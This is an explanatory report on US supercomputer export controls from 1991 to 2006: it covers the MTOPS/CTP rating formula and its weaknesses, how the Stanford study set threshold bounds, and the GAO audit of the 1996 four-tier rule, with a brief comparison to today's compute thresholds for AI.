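# US Supercomputer Export Thresholds and What They Suggest About Numerical Limits on Computing

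## What were the supercomputer thresholds, and what were they for?

From the early 1990s until 2006, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers based on their theoretical speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Exporters calculated a machine's speed, and if it exceeded a threshold in the regulations, they needed the government's permission to ship it to certain countries. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold, from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and a new threshold. A rule that imposes a legal duty once a measured quantity of computing passes a stated number is a numerical compute trigger. Governments have since written such rules for AI chips and for training AI models, and the supercomputer thresholds offer an earlier case to compare them with.

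### Licenses, agencies and aims

An export license is official permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. US law lets the President require a license for items that may pose a national security or foreign policy concern, and lift the requirement when those concerns change. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes the system as a way of managing risk, since some countries and items pose less risk than others.

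Computers came under these powers because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), lists uses ranging from weather forecasting and climate modeling to simulating nuclear tests. The Commerce Department ran the licensing system through its Bureau of Export Administration, but the departments of Defense, State and Energy also had a say in where to set the thresholds. The Energy Department had an interest because it oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

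In June 1991, White House press secretary Fitzwater (1991) announced that the United States and Japan regarded supercomputers as a strategic concern, particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles, and that both considered export controls very important for stopping the spread of such weapons. The following year, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that supercomputers also mattered for code-breaking, strategic defense and anti-submarine warfare.

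*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, reduces the case for the controls to three premises. The first is that some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers. The second is that some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on such problems. The third is that the computers have features that make effective control possible. The policy is justified only if the first two premises hold, and officials can carry it out only if the third does. During the Cold War, the third was the easiest to take for granted because of the features the machines had then.

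### The machines

A processor carries out a program's instructions, and its speed is usually measured by how many arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, it can complete in a second. Scientists mostly count floating-point operations, which involve numbers with a fractional part. A computer that performs a million of them each second runs at one Mflops. MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) are roughly equivalent to Mflops, but they also count other kinds of arithmetic and adjust for the length of the numbers. A machine's rating in MTOPS is called its composite theoretical performance (CTP).

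The first high-speed computers, such as IBM's 704 and STRETCH, carried out one operation for each instruction. From the late 1960s, designers developed the vector processor, which applies a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. Vector processors suit simulations of weather or explosions, which repeat the same calculation at thousands of points. The Cray-1, a vector machine of the 1970s, had a theoretical peak of 160 Mflops.

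Another way to gain speed is to split a problem into parts and have many processors work on them at once. The processors may share a cabinet, as in a massively parallel machine, or sit in separate computers that a network and software join into a cluster. US military researchers were already combining computers in the 1960s, but the practice became common among commercial users only in the 1990s. The rules define a high-performance computer (HPC) as one rated above the government's control level. When officials wrote the first thresholds, an HPC was nearly always a single machine.

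There were also very few supercomputers in the world, and US firms made almost all of them, with ratings in the low hundreds of MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) explains why such products were easy to police. They were large and heavy, came from a few suppliers in runs of tens or hundreds, carried serial numbers, and kept internal records of who used them. They also needed their maker's help with training, repairs and upgrades, often for as long as they ran. A stolen machine would therefore have been hard to move unseen and even harder to keep running.

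Microprocessors, the single-chip processors inside personal computers and workstations, had none of these properties. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) notes that manufacturers made the common types in volumes of 100,000 or more, and that tens or hundreds of them would fit in a suitcase. Builders of massively parallel machines were already using them.

### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

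The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep Western goods and technology from adding to the military strength of the Soviet bloc. The committee, which was not based on a treaty, met in Paris and kept a common list of restricted goods. Its members could block one another's exports. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was the only one of the 17 members that controlled re-exports, meaning the resale of goods by the first foreign buyer to a third country.

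Until the mid-1980s, nearly every sale of a computer to a communist government needed official approval. The personal computer made that impractical, because factories in many countries were making millions of small machines and selling them through large numbers of dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. From then on, the government needed a way to distinguish low-end machines for a mass market from high-end machines for a few specialized customers.

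Accounts differ on how well CoCom had worked. Goodman and colleagues know of few cases in which a country of concern covertly acquired and used a Western high-performance computer during the Cold War, and they judge the policy a remarkable success. Galeev and Sastry emphasize weak enforcement. They list smuggled mainframes, industrial control computers and supercomputers, and count the 1983 diversion of a VAX among the serious cases. Part of the disagreement is over which machines to count. The VAX was a minicomputer, and minicomputers were diverted more easily than the big vector machines because they were smaller and more common.

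CoCom dealt only with communist states, but the United States had begun to worry about other countries that might build nuclear weapons. Japanese firms had also become serious rivals in supercomputers, so a customer that the United States refused could try Japan. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries. The Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group that opposed looser controls, described the aim in *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* as denying the machines to countries that were trying to develop nuclear arsenals. It named India, Israel and Pakistan as states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that were secretly building warheads.

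For the agreement's first seven years, the two governments controlled the ten or so fastest computers by model name and added any new model that exceeded 100 Mflops. The Commerce Department published no regulations and settled the terms of each sale informally with the manufacturer. Companies came to regard the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japan was holding its own firms to a looser standard.

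Congress responded in 1988 with a law that required the department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. The department first proposed 160 Mflops, the peak of the Cray-1. In January 1990 it instead suggested three levels, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, which would trigger different degrees of security depending mainly on the destination. Before the department had settled on a definition, the United States and Japan renegotiated their agreement, and in June 1991 they adopted a single threshold of 195 MTOPS. Each side gained 30 days to review the other's license applications. Industry had wanted a numerical definition, which let exporters calculate whether a machine was a supercomputer. Previously, that had depended on private dealings with officials.

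The supercomputer definition was the highest of several thresholds. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised it to 1,500 MTOPS and also set lower thresholds for ordinary licensing. Most destinations could receive computers of up to 260 MTOPS without an individual license, and many friendly countries could receive computers of up to 500 or 1,000 MTOPS. Exports to Iran and Syria required a license starting at 6 MTOPS. Supercomputer exports were subject to special security conditions in addition to the license.

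CoCom dissolved in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is a voluntary group whose members keep common lists of sensitive goods and report certain sales and refusals to one another. No member can veto another's exports, and a member may sell what another has refused to sell. The effectiveness of a US threshold therefore depended much more after the Cold War on whether other suppliers chose to follow it.

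### The four tiers of 1996

President Clinton announced a new structure for computer export controls on October 6, 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect on January 22, 1996. The rule removed the word "supercomputer" from the regulations and sorted every country into one of four computer tiers, each with its own limit.

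| Tier | Countries | Individual license required | Treatment of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Turkey | At no speed | Not applicable |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, much of Africa, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, Hungary | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approved |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, most of the Middle East, the rest of the former Soviet Union | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers or uses; above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone | Case by case for military and weapons-related buyers or uses; generally approved for others |
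| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | For nearly all computers (from 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria) | Generally denied |

According to GAO, officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: weapons programs and other activities of concern, membership in nonproliferation and export control agreements, an effective export control system, relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and the country's record in earlier licensing. Tier 3 therefore included countries as different as Israel, Russia, China, Estonia, Andorra and Vanuatu. Laos appeared in the lists for both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

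Tier 3 was central to the scheme because its limit depended on the customer as well as the country. The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a graphics workstation rated at 5,000 MTOPS, which a company could send to a civilian user in India without an individual license. The company would have needed an individual license to send the same workstation to an Indian missile laboratory, or to send one rated at 8,000 MTOPS to any buyer in India.

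The civilian sale was possible because of a license exception, a standing permission to export without an individual license if the sale meets stated conditions. (The January 1996 rule called this a "general license"; the Commerce Department adopted the new name in March, when it reorganized its regulations.) The exporter judges whether the sale meets the conditions and certifies on the export documents that it does. For computers, the conditions went beyond the MTOPS limit. The buyer could not resell the machine abroad without authorization or let nationals of Tier 4 countries use it, even remotely. Banks and certain other commercial users could let those nationals use the machine but not program it.

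License exceptions moved a lot of work from the government to the seller. GAO reports that the number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Companies now had to decide whether they needed a license, and in Tier 3 that meant deciding whether a customer was civilian or military. GAO thought this was especially difficult in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell the two apart.

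Where a license was still necessary, officials could attach conditions from the Bureau of Export Administration's list of 36 safeguards. Under the stricter ones, security staff supervised the installation around the clock and inspected its usage logs daily, only the exporter's representatives could change the operating system, and an independent consultant audited the site every quarter at the buyer's expense. A university might have to set up a panel of experts to review each department's requests for computer time. Banks, insurers and operators of reservation systems usually faced a shorter list. Supervision this close was practical for a few dozen large installations but would not have been for thousands of workstations.

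Besides blocking some sales, the administration wanted to track sales worldwide and learn from them how foreign militaries might be using high-performance computing. Exporters therefore had to record the buyer, price, rating and intended use of every computer they shipped abroad that was rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more. A threshold could help with monitoring even where nobody expected it to stop a sale.

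The license requirements, exceptions and record-keeping rules all depended on a computer's CTP rating. To decide whether a computer qualified for an exception, exporters were to use its CTP "to the exclusion of other technical parameters," apart from a few special cases such as missile-related equipment and fast 3D graphics hardware. They were not to consider memory, software or the speed of the connections between processors.

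## How was a computer's rating calculated, and what did it miss?

Exporters needed a way to calculate a computer's CTP that officials in several countries would accept. Governments had previously used a calculated figure called the Processing Data Rate, which NIST, the federal standards institute, described in the late 1980s as essentially the speed at which a machine processed bits. The rate's definitions had evolved over 15 to 20 years, and parts of them were hard to interpret. According to Goodman and colleagues, CoCom adopted CTP in June 1990, a year before the United States and Japan agreed on their threshold of 195 MTOPS.

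The formula appears in a technical note at the end of Category 4, the computer chapter of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001). The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list of December 1998 contains the same note, so member countries had a common method.

### The formula

The calculation starts with the computing element, typically a single arithmetic unit inside a processor. One chip may contain several. The exporter finds each element's speed, adjusts it for the length of the numbers the element handles, and then combines the adjusted speeds into a rating lower than their simple sum.

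The speed is the effective calculating rate, R. For an element that does floating-point arithmetic, R is 1 divided by the time the element takes for one addition or one multiplication, whichever is faster. If the time is in microseconds, R is in millions of operations per second. Whole-number arithmetic counts for less, so for an element that does nothing else, R is normally 1 divided by three times the time for an addition.

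Most processors of the 1990s were pipelined, meaning they worked on several operations at once, each at a different stage, and could finish one every clock cycle. For these processors, the exporter uses one clock cycle as the time per operation. If an element completes two additions in a cycle, the time is half a cycle. If it completes an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle, the exporter treats it as two elements.

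The adjustment for word length, L, depends on the number of bits in each number (WL):

L = 1/3 + WL/96

A 64-bit operation counts in full because its L is 1, while a 32-bit operation counts for two-thirds and a 16-bit operation for half. Multiplying R by L gives the element's theoretical performance, TP. If an element can handle numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest TP.

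A machine with a single element has a CTP equal to its TP. For larger machines, the exporter lists the elements from fastest to slowest and adds them up:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The fastest element counts in full. The coefficients, C, reduce the contribution of the others, since processors working on one problem lose time exchanging data and waiting for one another. If the elements share memory, every coefficient is 0.75. If they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, the coefficients fall as the machine grows:

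| Position of the element | Coefficient with separate memory |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| 257th and beyond | 0.30 × k |

The factor k reflects the speed of the connections. It is the combined maximum data rate of an element's channels, in megabytes per second, divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Exporters leave k out for the 2nd to 12th elements if each exceeds 50 MTOPS. If a machine uses both arrangements, they first add up the elements that share memory and then combine the groups.

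Exporters do not count chips that only run disks or displays toward a computer's rating. They also do not add together the performance of computers joined by an ordinary local network, an omission that became important as clusters spread.

### One processor and 128

A hypothetical processor runs at 500 megahertz and can finish one 64-bit floating-point addition or multiplication per cycle. Each cycle lasts 0.002 microseconds, so R is 1/0.002, or 500. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, so the processor's CTP is 500 × 1, or 500 MTOPS.

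Now suppose the chip can add and multiply in the same cycle. It then has two elements of 500 MTOPS that share memory, so its CTP is 500 + 0.75 × 500, or 875 MTOPS. A scientist would give its peak speed as 1,000 Mflops. A separate 64-bit whole-number unit that can run at the same time would add another 125 MTOPS and bring the rating to 1,000 MTOPS.

For a multiprocessor machine, take 128 of the simpler 500-MTOPS processors. Give each its own memory, and connect them by channels that carry at least 20 megabytes per second, so that k is 1:

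CTP = 500 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 64 × 0.45) = 36,125 MTOPS

The processors' individual ratings add up to 64,000 MTOPS, so the machine's rating is 56 percent of the total. If all 128 processors shared one memory, the rating would be 48,125. With separate memories and channels of only 10 megabytes per second, k would drop to 0.5 from the 13th processor onward, and the rating would be 20,375. How a builder connected the processors could therefore change a large machine's rating by a factor of more than two.

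### Checking the published ratings

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, officials set the last MTOPS threshold, 190,000, in response to Intel's Itanium chip, which had a CTP of 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular 32-processor server with a CTP of 190,000. At first sight, these two figures do not fit the formula. If each Itanium counts as one element, the formula gives 157,625 MTOPS for 32 of them sharing memory. Simply multiplying 6,500 by 32 gives 208,000.

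The discrepancy disappears if each chip contains several elements. With shared memory, the formula adds 75 percent of the combined TP of all the elements to 25 percent of the TP of the fastest one. It adds that 25 percent only once per machine, however many chips the machine has. In a chip with many elements, all but one already count at 75 percent, so a second chip adds nearly as much to the rating as the first.

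Intel has published ratings for later Itaniums that follow this pattern. Each is exactly 30.5 or 60.5 times the chip's clock speed in megahertz, as expected for chips with four and eight cores (complete processors on one chip) if each core contributes 7.5 and the bonus is 0.5. Assuming that the first Itanium did as much work per cycle and ran at 800 megahertz, the formula gives 6,400 MTOPS for one processor and 192,400 for 32, and the published pair looks like these figures rounded.

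In December 2000, GAO reported a similar pair of ratings, an expected 6,100 MTOPS for a new microprocessor and about 24,000 for a computer with four of them. Four times 6,100 is 24,400, while treating each chip as one element and discounting each added chip by a quarter would give only 19,825. The actual discount for each added processor in a server built from modern chips was therefore only a few percent, not the quarter that the regulations appeared to apply. Such a small discount made little allowance for the delay that occurs when processors compete for access to shared memory.

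### Why regulators wanted a calculation

According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration), a rating for export control must be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, and it must give each computer a single number.

A calculated rating suited these purposes because an exporter could work it out from a machine's specifications without running anything. The technical note also kept companies from advertising a fast machine to customers and declaring a slow one to the government. It required exporters to use the shortest execution times the manufacturer certified, and to assume that several units worked simultaneously if a manual or brochure claimed they could.

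A computer's speed in a test depends on its software as well as its hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that an efficient compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) and careful tuning can sometimes double an application's speed. If a license had depended on a test, officials would have had to specify the software and settings, and a buyer could have changed both after delivery.

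CTP also applied to very different machines. Goodman and colleagues explain that it could rate both low-end and high-end computers, and the technical note includes a rule for processors that do no arithmetic and only perform logical operations on bits. Such machines would have scored zero in Mflops, although they can be useful for code-breaking.

The drawback of this approach is that it measures a theoretical maximum. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance*, a page from an online library of mathematical software, wryly defines this kind of figure as the speed "the vendor is guaranteed never to exceed."

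### Clock speed, memory and connections

By 2000, government and industry experts had told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and needed replacing. GAO mainly objected that the rating depended "heavily, if not exclusively," on a processor's clock rate. It did not account for the time needed to retrieve data from memory, the speed of the buses that carry data inside the machine, or how processors were connected.

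Intel's ratings support the point about clock speed. On its list for the Pentium Gold, a line of inexpensive desktop and laptop chips, the ratings are 54.5 times the clock speed in megahertz. (One of these chips, the G5620, has a CTP of 218,000 MTOPS, above the last MTOPS threshold.) But "exclusively" is too strong, because the multiple differs between families of chips according to how many operations they complete per cycle. The rating is the product of clock speed and operations per cycle, and neither depends on how quickly data arrives.

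A simple model shows why memory matters. Suppose a processor can do 1,000 million operations per second, each operation needs 8 bytes from memory, and the memory delivers 1,000 megabytes per second. The arithmetic for one operation takes 0.001 microseconds, and fetching the data takes 0.008. If one step follows the other, the machine completes about 111 million operations per second. Doubling the clock speed would double its rating, but the machine would still complete only about 118 million.

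The formula made some allowance for this problem in small machines. If processors had to take turns using a single channel to memory, and none exceeded 30 MTOPS, exporters could divide the coefficient of 0.75 by the number of processors. Four processors of 20 MTOPS each would then have a combined rating of about 31 MTOPS, instead of 65 under the usual method. This reduction applied only to machines of up to 194 MTOPS, just below the first supercomputer threshold, even if the processors in a larger machine also had to take turns.

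GAO's criticism about connections also needs some qualification, because the factor k does reduce the rating of a machine with slow channels, as the example of 128 processors shows. But k reached its maximum at 20 megabytes per second, and channels soon exceeded that speed. By 2001, the national security controls in *Category 4* covered equipment for linking separate computers only if it could carry more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, over 60 times as much. Any reasonably modern parallel machine would have received the full coefficient, whether its connections were mediocre or excellent.

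Goodman and colleagues had raised a related objection in 1995. Some military systems, such as those for command and communications, depend mainly on how well computers exchange information. A threshold based on processing power did not cover many such uses, and Goodman and colleagues warned the government not to assume that the policy was limiting these uses.

### How large were the errors?

In December 1997, government officials, industry representatives and academics met under the Defense Department's auspices to decide whether MTOPS was still good enough. According to GAO's summary, they thought the measure still worked for a single computing element and needed only modest refinements for machines with many elements. But because designs varied so much, the performance of delivered systems could differ from the rating by up to a factor of two, and they thought rapid changes in technology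 might soon widen the gap. They recommended reviewing any export control measure every two years.

An error of that size was large compared with some of the changes officials made to the limits. In August 2000, for example, they raised the Tier 3 limit from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS, an increase of 40 percent. Two machines on opposite sides of either limit could easily have been equally useful to a buyer. The Commerce Department's technical advisory committee on information systems warned GAO that exporters of equally capable machines would face different rules.

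Counting operations on short numbers caused another error. In the late 1990s, chipmakers added multimedia extensions to ordinary microprocessors. These instructions process several short numbers at once, which is useful for sound and video. Exporters had to include such operations when they calculated a CTP. In the rule that replaced the formula, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) concluded that this overstated the scientific capability of systems built from these chips by as much as a factor of two.

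For example, the invented 500-MTOPS processor could gain a multimedia unit that completes two 32-bit floating-point additions per cycle. The unit's R is 1,000 and its L is two-thirds, so its TP is 667. If it can run alongside the main unit, the chip's rating rises to 667 + 0.75 × 500, or about 1,042 MTOPS. But a simulation that needs 64-bit accuracy can use only the main unit, so it runs no faster than before.

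This change inflated the ratings of cheap chips much more than those of vector supercomputers. Vector machines also tended to achieve a larger share of their theoretical peak on real problems, which CTP did not reflect. The Bureau of Industry and Security says CTP "arguably" understated the performance of vector machines compared with collections of ordinary processors. Its guide states more firmly that experts agreed CTP no longer ranked machines correctly. The later formula gives a vector processor three times the weight of any other kind.

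### The case for keeping it

Defenders of CTP could reply that any simple measure would have had similar problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which argued for replacing the formula, says that CTP worked effectively for more than a decade and that no simple metric can account for all the differences between machines and applications unless someone runs benchmarks (standard test programs). It said it wanted the replacement to be reasonably accurate and fair to exporters. If software tuning can double an application's speed, benchmarks would not necessarily have been more precise than the 1997 experts thought MTOPS was. A measure that other governments also accepted was valuable even when its results were rough, because it gave exporters in different countries the same standard.

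The speed at which limits rose strengthens this defense. The threshold doubled nearly ten times between 1991 and 2002, so a rating that was wrong by a factor of two was off by little more than one year's increase. With perfectly accurate ratings, officials would still have had to raise the limit repeatedly.

This argument works best for errors that affect all machines alike. If every rating were twice as high as it should be, officials could double the threshold and control the same machines. But CTP overstated the performance of the cheapest and most widely available machines, and probably understated that of the specialized ones that worried officials most. No threshold could correct that, because one high enough to exempt an ordinary server would also exempt a vector machine with the same rating and greater military value.

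CTP had also become much harder to calculate. To rate a chip with several elements, an exporter had to construct a sequence of instructions that started the slowest element first and the fastest last, check which elements were active in each cycle, and find the combination with the highest total. For some computers this required confidential design details, and even then, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, experts struggled to agree on the correct value.

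## How did officials decide where a threshold should sit?

The CTP formula gave every computer a number, but officials still had to decide which number should trigger a license. Until 1995 they mostly did so by bargaining with one another, with manufacturers and with Japan. In 1993, for example, the Clinton administration wanted to raise the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500 after talks with Japan. Goodman and colleagues thought that much of this discussion lacked good data or a clear method, and that the government tended to put off reviews until industry forced one.

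The Stanford study grew out of a review that began in early 1995. An interagency group chaired by the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, wanted an evaluation of the agreement with Japan before that year's talks. The Stanford team had about three months. They interviewed people who ran defense programs on high-performance computers, collected sales and technical information from manufacturers, and used a Defense Department survey of about 700 computing applications, such as designing an aircraft or processing radar images.

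Officials turned two of the three premises behind the controls, which concerned important problems, capable countries and controllable machines, into numbers. The premise about controllable machines sets the lower bound at the performance of the most powerful machines that governments can no longer control. The premise about important problems sets the upper bound at the performance required by the least demanding military applications above that level. A valid threshold has to lie between the two. If there is no gap, any threshold will either restrict machines that buyers can get anyway or release machines powerful enough for important military applications.

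The premise about countries did not determine where the threshold should sit. Goodman and colleagues thought the premise was plainly true of several countries, but they left the detailed judgment to foreign policy officials and intelligence agencies. This later became one of the main criticisms of the 1996 rule.

### The lower bound

Controllability is whether government and industry can in practice track and deny exports of a class of machine at a cost they will bear. It is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on how much cost people think is tolerable. In 1995 nobody could control personal computers, and almost everyone agreed that the largest supercomputers were still controllable. The lower bound lay somewhere between them. Goodman and colleagues used six factors to find it:

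- Physical size. Small machines are easier to move, and they run without special rooms, cooling or power supplies.
- Age. Owners replace old machines and resell them, and the manufacturer may lose track of where they go. One maker of high-end computers said that customers removed half of its machines within four years.
- Ease of upgrading, or scalability. If a buyer can add processors without the manufacturer's help, a small machine that needed no license can become a large one that would have needed one.
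- Number of units in use. A company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Manufacturers' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand.
- Sales channels. A manufacturer that delivers directly to customers knows where its machines are, while one that sells in bulk to dealers may not.
- Price of the cheapest version. Many universities and corporate departments could spend up to about half a million dollars on their own authority, so machines below that price had a much larger market.

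The team worried most about symmetric multiprocessors, in which several processors share one memory. Workstation makers had begun selling them in large numbers only in the previous three years. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge and $1.2 million for the full version with 18 processors. Owners could upgrade most symmetric multiprocessors just by switching them off, inserting more processor boards and restarting them. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand machines in its Challenge series, many through other firms. The company was confident that it still knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each now contained.

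A new computer model becomes uncontrollable only after sales have built up and a second-hand market has developed, which Goodman and colleagues assumed took about two years. On that assumption, the machines that would set the lower bound in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995, which made short-term forecasting fairly easy. They put the bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 (given as 4,000 to 5,000 in their summary), 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

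The two-year lag was a judgment, and the team pointed out that it might be too long. Workstation makers often sold 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime total in its first two years, so some models might become uncontrollable after only one year. In that case, thresholds between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would start to become obsolete in 1996.

The lower bound also depended on what computers countries of concern could build themselves, since denying a country something it already makes achieves little. In 1992, for instance, India combined Western microprocessors into a machine with a peak of 1,500 Mflops. But by 1995 American multiprocessors had overtaken almost all such projects, so Western machines determined the bound. Although most clusters of workstations were uncontrollable, Goodman and colleagues decided not to raise the bound further to account for them, because clusters performed well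 on only some kinds of problem.

### The upper bound

To find the upper bound, the team asked the people who ran each application for the least powerful computer on which they could do the job usefully, and looked up that computer's CTP. The answer often depended on how soon they needed the results. A slower machine may eventually produce the same result, but a warning of an incoming missile is worthless if it arrives late, and aircraft designers work much better if they get their results overnight.

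The computing power needed for a given problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Meanwhile, the lower bound for a threshold, set by the most powerful computers that export controls cannot restrict, keeps rising. It eventually exceeds what each application needs, and after that export controls cannot deny anyone the hardware for that application.

By 1995 this had already happened to most of the applications that Goodman and colleagues examined. They plotted about 600 from military research, design and testing, and a large number required less than 1,000 MTOPS. Above the lower bound, they found one group of applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another, mostly in military operations such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000. There were also still machines to control, since at least 250 of the computers on the June 1995 Top500 list, a public ranking of the world's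 most powerful installed computers, were rated above the lower bound.

The gap in mid-1995 therefore ran from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. The team forecast that the lower bound would pass the start of the 7,000 group of applications in 1997, making the group at 10,000 the new upper bound, and would pass 10,000 before 2000. The upper bound jumps from one group of applications to the next, and new applications can appear above it as computers improve.

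Goodman and colleagues described two ways the gap could disappear. Uncontrollable machines might become powerful enough for every application that mattered, or the most powerful computers might be only slightly ahead of the uncontrollable ones, leaving almost nothing to control. They thought the second could happen if the industry moved from building powerful individual machines with special technology to selling ordinary components that buyers could combine.

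### Choosing a number in the gap

The framework gives a range of valid thresholds, and the choice within it depends on what the government wants. It can set the threshold at the lower bound and control everything it is able to control. It can set it just below the upper bound, on the grounds that releasing machines no important application requires costs nothing in security. Or it can go somewhat higher and give up a few applications if a large number of sales depend on it. Goodman and colleagues did not recommend a single figure, but they compared four ranges:

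| Threshold (MTOPS) | Assessment in 1995 |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls whatever is controllable, but rapidly becomes obsolete in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few further applications and remains workable through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Releases several significant applications, with little compelling reason to do so yet |
| 10,000–15,000 | Releases key applications, at a significant and for now unnecessary cost to security |

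The short-term economic case for a threshold as high as 7,000 was weak, because manufacturers had sold only tens of machines at that level worldwide, for several million dollars each. But the team expected machines of similar power to cost less than a million dollars within one to three years, and demand to grow as a result.

They also thought a threshold at the bottom of the range could prompt officials to look more closely at individual sales, even if it could not stop determined buyers. A numerical compute threshold needs much less precision for this purpose than for deciding which exports to forbid.

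The team advised the government to review both bounds at least once a year, because any threshold would soon be outdated and they doubted that detailed forecasts would stay accurate for much longer than a year. Updating the lower bound would be quick and cheap, because officials could use manufacturers' brochures, trade publications and market estimates. The upper bound was harder, because nobody had systematically recorded how much computing defense applications required. The team proposed that the government list the applications it most wanted to protect and remove each one when it could be run at comparable cost on uncontrollable machines. They suggested that those who wanted looser controls should share the burden of showing that this had happened.

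This difference in the quality of evidence favored higher thresholds. Anyone could show from a catalog that the lower bound had risen, while the case for keeping thresholds where they were depended on military information that was secret, out of date or missing.

### From the study to the 1996 rule

The main limits in the January 1996 rule resemble the study's numbers. The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was close to both the forecast lower bound for 1997 and the first group of military applications. The second group began at 10,000 MTOPS, the Tier 2 limit. According to GAO, officials used the study's findings to set the thresholds, and when they announced the changes they emphasized that machines up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997 and that many national security applications ran at or above 10,000.

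The limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers in Tier 3 is harder to explain. It was less than half the lower bound for 1995, so by the study's reasoning it covered machines that the government could not control.

GAO published its audit of the decision in September 1998. Senator Thad Cochran had requested it after American computers reached nuclear weapons facilities in Russia and China. GAO examined how officials had chosen the thresholds and what evidence they had, but did not try to work out what the thresholds should have been.

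GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis in the study to support its conclusion that machines below certain levels were uncontrollable. The study gave only vague cutoffs for its six factors, such as a range of 200 to several thousand units. It also concluded that the cost of stopping leakage to countries of concern was no longer tolerable, without estimating that cost. In GAO's view, a realistic assessment would have required actual data on the machines, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison with other ways of extending control.

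The executive branch raised the thresholds before anyone had assessed how countries of concern could use high-performance computers for military purposes. The government had asked the Stanford team to examine this question, but the team's study included only a general table of selected countries' abilities and discussed only American applications in detail. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary information. A former Defense Department official said the department had not performed a threat assessment because nobody had told it to.

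The Defense Department replied that it had considered the risks and that the study was only one of many sources. GAO asked for the others and received little that addressed the question. GAO staff described these sources at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing on the day the audit came out (*GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). The sources included an intelligence ranking of countries by general proliferation activity, a technical study by a defense research institute, and an internet search whose results officials had not kept. The National Security Council declined to meet with the auditors.

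Officials told GAO that the agencies had agreed on the 2,000 MTOPS limit to be conservative. When GAO asked for minutes of the meetings, officials said there were none. The limit applied only to buyers with military or weapons connections, so one possible justification is that it could have worked as the kind of trigger for closer scrutiny that the Stanford team had described. But GAO found no record that officials had reasoned this way.

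Harold Johnson, who presented the audit, criticized the study less strongly than some senators wanted. When Cochran asked whether it lacked credibility, Johnson said he did not want to be so harsh, but that it had real limitations. Cochran then asked whether a computer could count as uncontrollable just because government and industry were unwilling to pay to control it. Johnson agreed that the definition could be read that way. He accepted the general idea but said it required figures for costs and risks, which the study did not provide.

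A weakness in the framework is that the lower bound, which looks like a fact about computers, is partly a decision about how much effort to make. A government that spent more on tracking machines, or tolerated more complaints from industry, could have kept the bound lower, at least for a time.

### Commerce's reply

William Reinsch, who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, testified after Johnson. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that GAO had "probably provided the right answer to the wrong question."

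One question was foreign availability, which is whether a country subject to controls can get comparable machines from suppliers outside the United States. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the controls, described it as a supply of comparable quality, in sufficient quantity and without restriction. GAO had found little foreign availability by that standard. Subsidiaries of American firms dominated foreign sales, and their main competitors were three Japanese companies. One German firm had sold several machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. Germany and Japan had controls similar to those of the United States, and China, India and Russia built only a few, comparatively weak computers of their own.

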